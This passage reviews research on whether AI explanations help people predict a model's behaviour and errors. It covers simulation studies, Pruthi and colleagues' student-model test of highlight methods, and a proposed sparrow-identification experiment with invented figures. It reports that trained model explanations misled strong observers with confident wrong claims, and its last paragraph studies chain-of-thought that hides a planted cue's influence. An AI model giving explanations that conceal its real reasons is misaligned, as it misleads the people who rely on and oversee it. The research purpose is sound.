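These gains may not carry over to other tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five observers predict what the models would do in altered situations. After extra training, the models' explanations helped weaker observers but misled stronger ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The paper suggests that its results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because of the type of task. The observers in both studies were language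 models, so neither study shows what people would learn from the explanations.

### Predicting the AI's errors

Someone deciding whether to accept an AI's advice would benefit most from knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) lists this as one aim of understanding a model. A direct test would show people new cases without the AI's answers and ask them to predict whether the AI will get each one right. If the AI gets half of them right, someone who always expects it to be right will score only 50%.

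The closest result so far is from Casolin and colleagues' bird experiment, in which example photographs helped people name one of the AI's wrong answers. But participants could see the explanation and did not have to judge whether the answer was wrong.

People can predict an AI's errors without knowing its reasons. A birdwatcher may expect mistakes on blurred photographs because those are hard for everyone. Researchers can account for this by choosing errors and correct answers that look equally difficult to people, and by including a group that sees the same practice cases without explanations. Even then, participants may learn where the AI fails without learning why. That could be enough to improve their decisions, so predicting errors is a better test of whether an explanation is useful than of whether it gives the AI's real reasons.

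### Training a student

Pruthi and colleagues treat an explanation as teaching material and compare it to notes from a university admissions committee. Applicants could study past applications and decisions, with or without the committee's reasons, and then predict decisions on new applications without seeing any reasons for those. If the reasons are informative, the applicants who studied them should predict better.

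The students in the main experiments were language models, which can learn from thousands of examples. In an earlier study, human students saw only 16 or 32 examples, too few to show clear differences between most explanation methods.

Pruthi and colleagues first tried explanations from people. They trained the student model to classify film reviews in which people had highlighted the passages that supported their judgement, then tested it on new reviews without highlights.

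| Training reviews | No explanations | Highlights guide the student's attention | Student also learns to predict the highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5% | 81.5% | 75.2% |
| 900 | 79.0% | 83.1% | 80.0% |
| 1,200 | 81.1% | 84.0% | 82.5% |

The student learned about as much from 600 reviews when highlights guided its attention as it did from 1,200 reviews without highlights. But when it had to predict the highlights as a second task, the highlights on 600 reviews gave no benefit. The score therefore depends on both what an explanation contains and how the student uses it.

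The researchers then compared seven automatic methods for highlighting the words that influenced an AI. These methods often highlight different words. The top 10% of words ranked by LIME overlapped by only 11% to 16% with the words chosen by the other methods, while random choices would overlap by 10%. Students learned most from integrated gradients and a method based on the AI's attention weights, and least from LIME and a simple gradient method. The ranking of the methods was fairly similar for different kinds of student.

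A machine student can also benefit from information that people can't understand. For example, a list of all the AI's weights would let a similar model copy it perfectly. Pruthi and colleagues avoid this by allowing only explanations in a form people can read, and by using students built differently from the AI. Even with these limits, the test does not show that a person would learn from the same highlights.

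### A study that joins the three questions

The design below would establish that an explanation is faithful, measure what each person learned from it and track the same person's decisions. No single experiment described so far does all three. The numbers in the design are invented for illustration.

Participants identify birds as song sparrows or Lincoln's sparrows, with advice from a simulated AI. The AI uses the streaks on the bird's breast when the breast is in full view. If the breast is hidden, it uses the perch instead, answering "song sparrow" for a branch and "Lincoln's sparrow" for reeds. The researchers wrote this rule, so they know the real reason for every answer. They can confirm it with an intervention test. Replacing a branch with reeds should change the answer when the breast is hidden but not when it is visible.

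In each set of 40 photographs, the AI relies on the streaks for 24 and gets about 22 of them right. It relies on the perch for the other 16 and gets about eight right, so its overall accuracy is 75%. Suppose a participant working alone has a 70% chance of being right on any photograph. If they follow the AI when it relies on the streaks and decide for themselves when it relies on the perch, they will get about 33 right (22 + 0.7 × 16), or 83%. Understanding the AI's reasons would therefore let people do better than either they or the AI could alone.

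The researchers randomly assign people to three groups:

- **Answer alone:** the AI's label.
- **Empty explanation:** the label with a fluent sentence that would fit any bird of that species, such as "The overall shape and colouring are typical of a song sparrow."
- **Real explanation:** the label with the AI's reason, such as "The breast is hidden and the bird is on a branch, which suggests a song sparrow."

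The two kinds of explanation should have the same length and tone, because confident wording made people report fewer errors in the experiment by Park and colleagues. The study then has four steps:

1. Everyone judges 40 photographs with the AI's label alone, giving a first decision before they see it and a final decision afterwards.
2. Everyone predicts the AI's answers to 20 altered photographs, with no explanations.
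3. Everyone judges 40 new photographs in the same way, this time with their own group's form of advice.
4. Everyone predicts the AI's answers to 20 new altered photographs, again with no explanations.

The altered photographs show birds on unexpected perches or with changed streaks. The AI gets half of them wrong, so participants can't predict its answers just by recognising the birds. They receive no feedback, so they can't learn from the AI's record which photographs it gets wrong. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tested in two phases whether explanations improve people's predictions.

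Each person then has two scores. The gain in understanding is the improvement in their predictions between steps 2 and 4. The gain in reliance is the change between steps 1 and 3 in how much more often they switch to right advice than to wrong advice:

Reliance score = RAIR − (1 − RSR)

The answer-alone group shows how much people improve through practice. The difference between the other two groups shows what the real reasons add beyond the effect of having any explanation.

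| Real explanation compared with the empty one | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Better understanding and better reliance, and the people who gained most in one gained most in the other | The explanation conveyed the AI's reasons, and people probably used them to judge its advice |
| Better understanding and better reliance, but individual gains are unrelated | The explanation may have improved decisions in another way, such as by drawing attention to the bird's breast |
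| Better understanding only | People learned the AI's reasons but did not use them to judge its advice |
| Better reliance only | The explanation helped people judge the advice without teaching them the AI's rule, or the prediction test missed what they learned |
| No difference, but both groups accept more right and wrong advice than the answer-alone group | The presence of an explanation persuaded people, whatever it contained |
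| No difference between any of the groups | People ignored the explanations or could not use them |

The individual analysis needs many participants because each person's reliance score is imprecise. In a set of 40 photographs, someone who is 70% accurate alone will be wrong at first about roughly nine that the AI gets right, and right about seven that it gets wrong. Their RAIR and RSR depend on only those 16 decisions. Statisticians call the share of variation in a score that reflects real differences between people its *reliability*, and low reliability hides correlations:

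Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Suppose the reliability is 0.64 for gains in understanding and 0.25 for gains in reliance. A true correlation of 0.40 between the two would then appear as 0.16. With 100 people per group, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±0.19, so the researchers could easily miss the relationship. With 400 per group, the interval would be about ±0.10.

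A correlation would not prove that understanding improved decisions, since attentive people may gain more on both scores. If attention alone produced the correlation, it should also appear in the group given empty explanations. The researchers could also teach the AI's rule directly to a fourth group before step 3. If people who clearly know the rule still accept the AI's worst advice, a better explanation of the rule is unlikely to help.

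Nobody knows the full rule a real language model follows, but researchers can plant a cue so that they know one reason for its answer. They could add a misleading note to a patient's file, such as a colleague's mistaken guess at the diagnosis, and collect cases in which the note changes the model's answer. They would then give doctors the same wrong diagnosis with a chain of thought that either mentions the note's influence or leaves it out, keeping the rest of the reasoning unchanged. The study would also need cases in which the note is correct, because doctors who see the note mentioned may reject more advice of every kind. If mentioning the note increases rejections of wrong diagnoses more than rejections of right ones, the faithful explanation has helped doctors tell good advice from bad.
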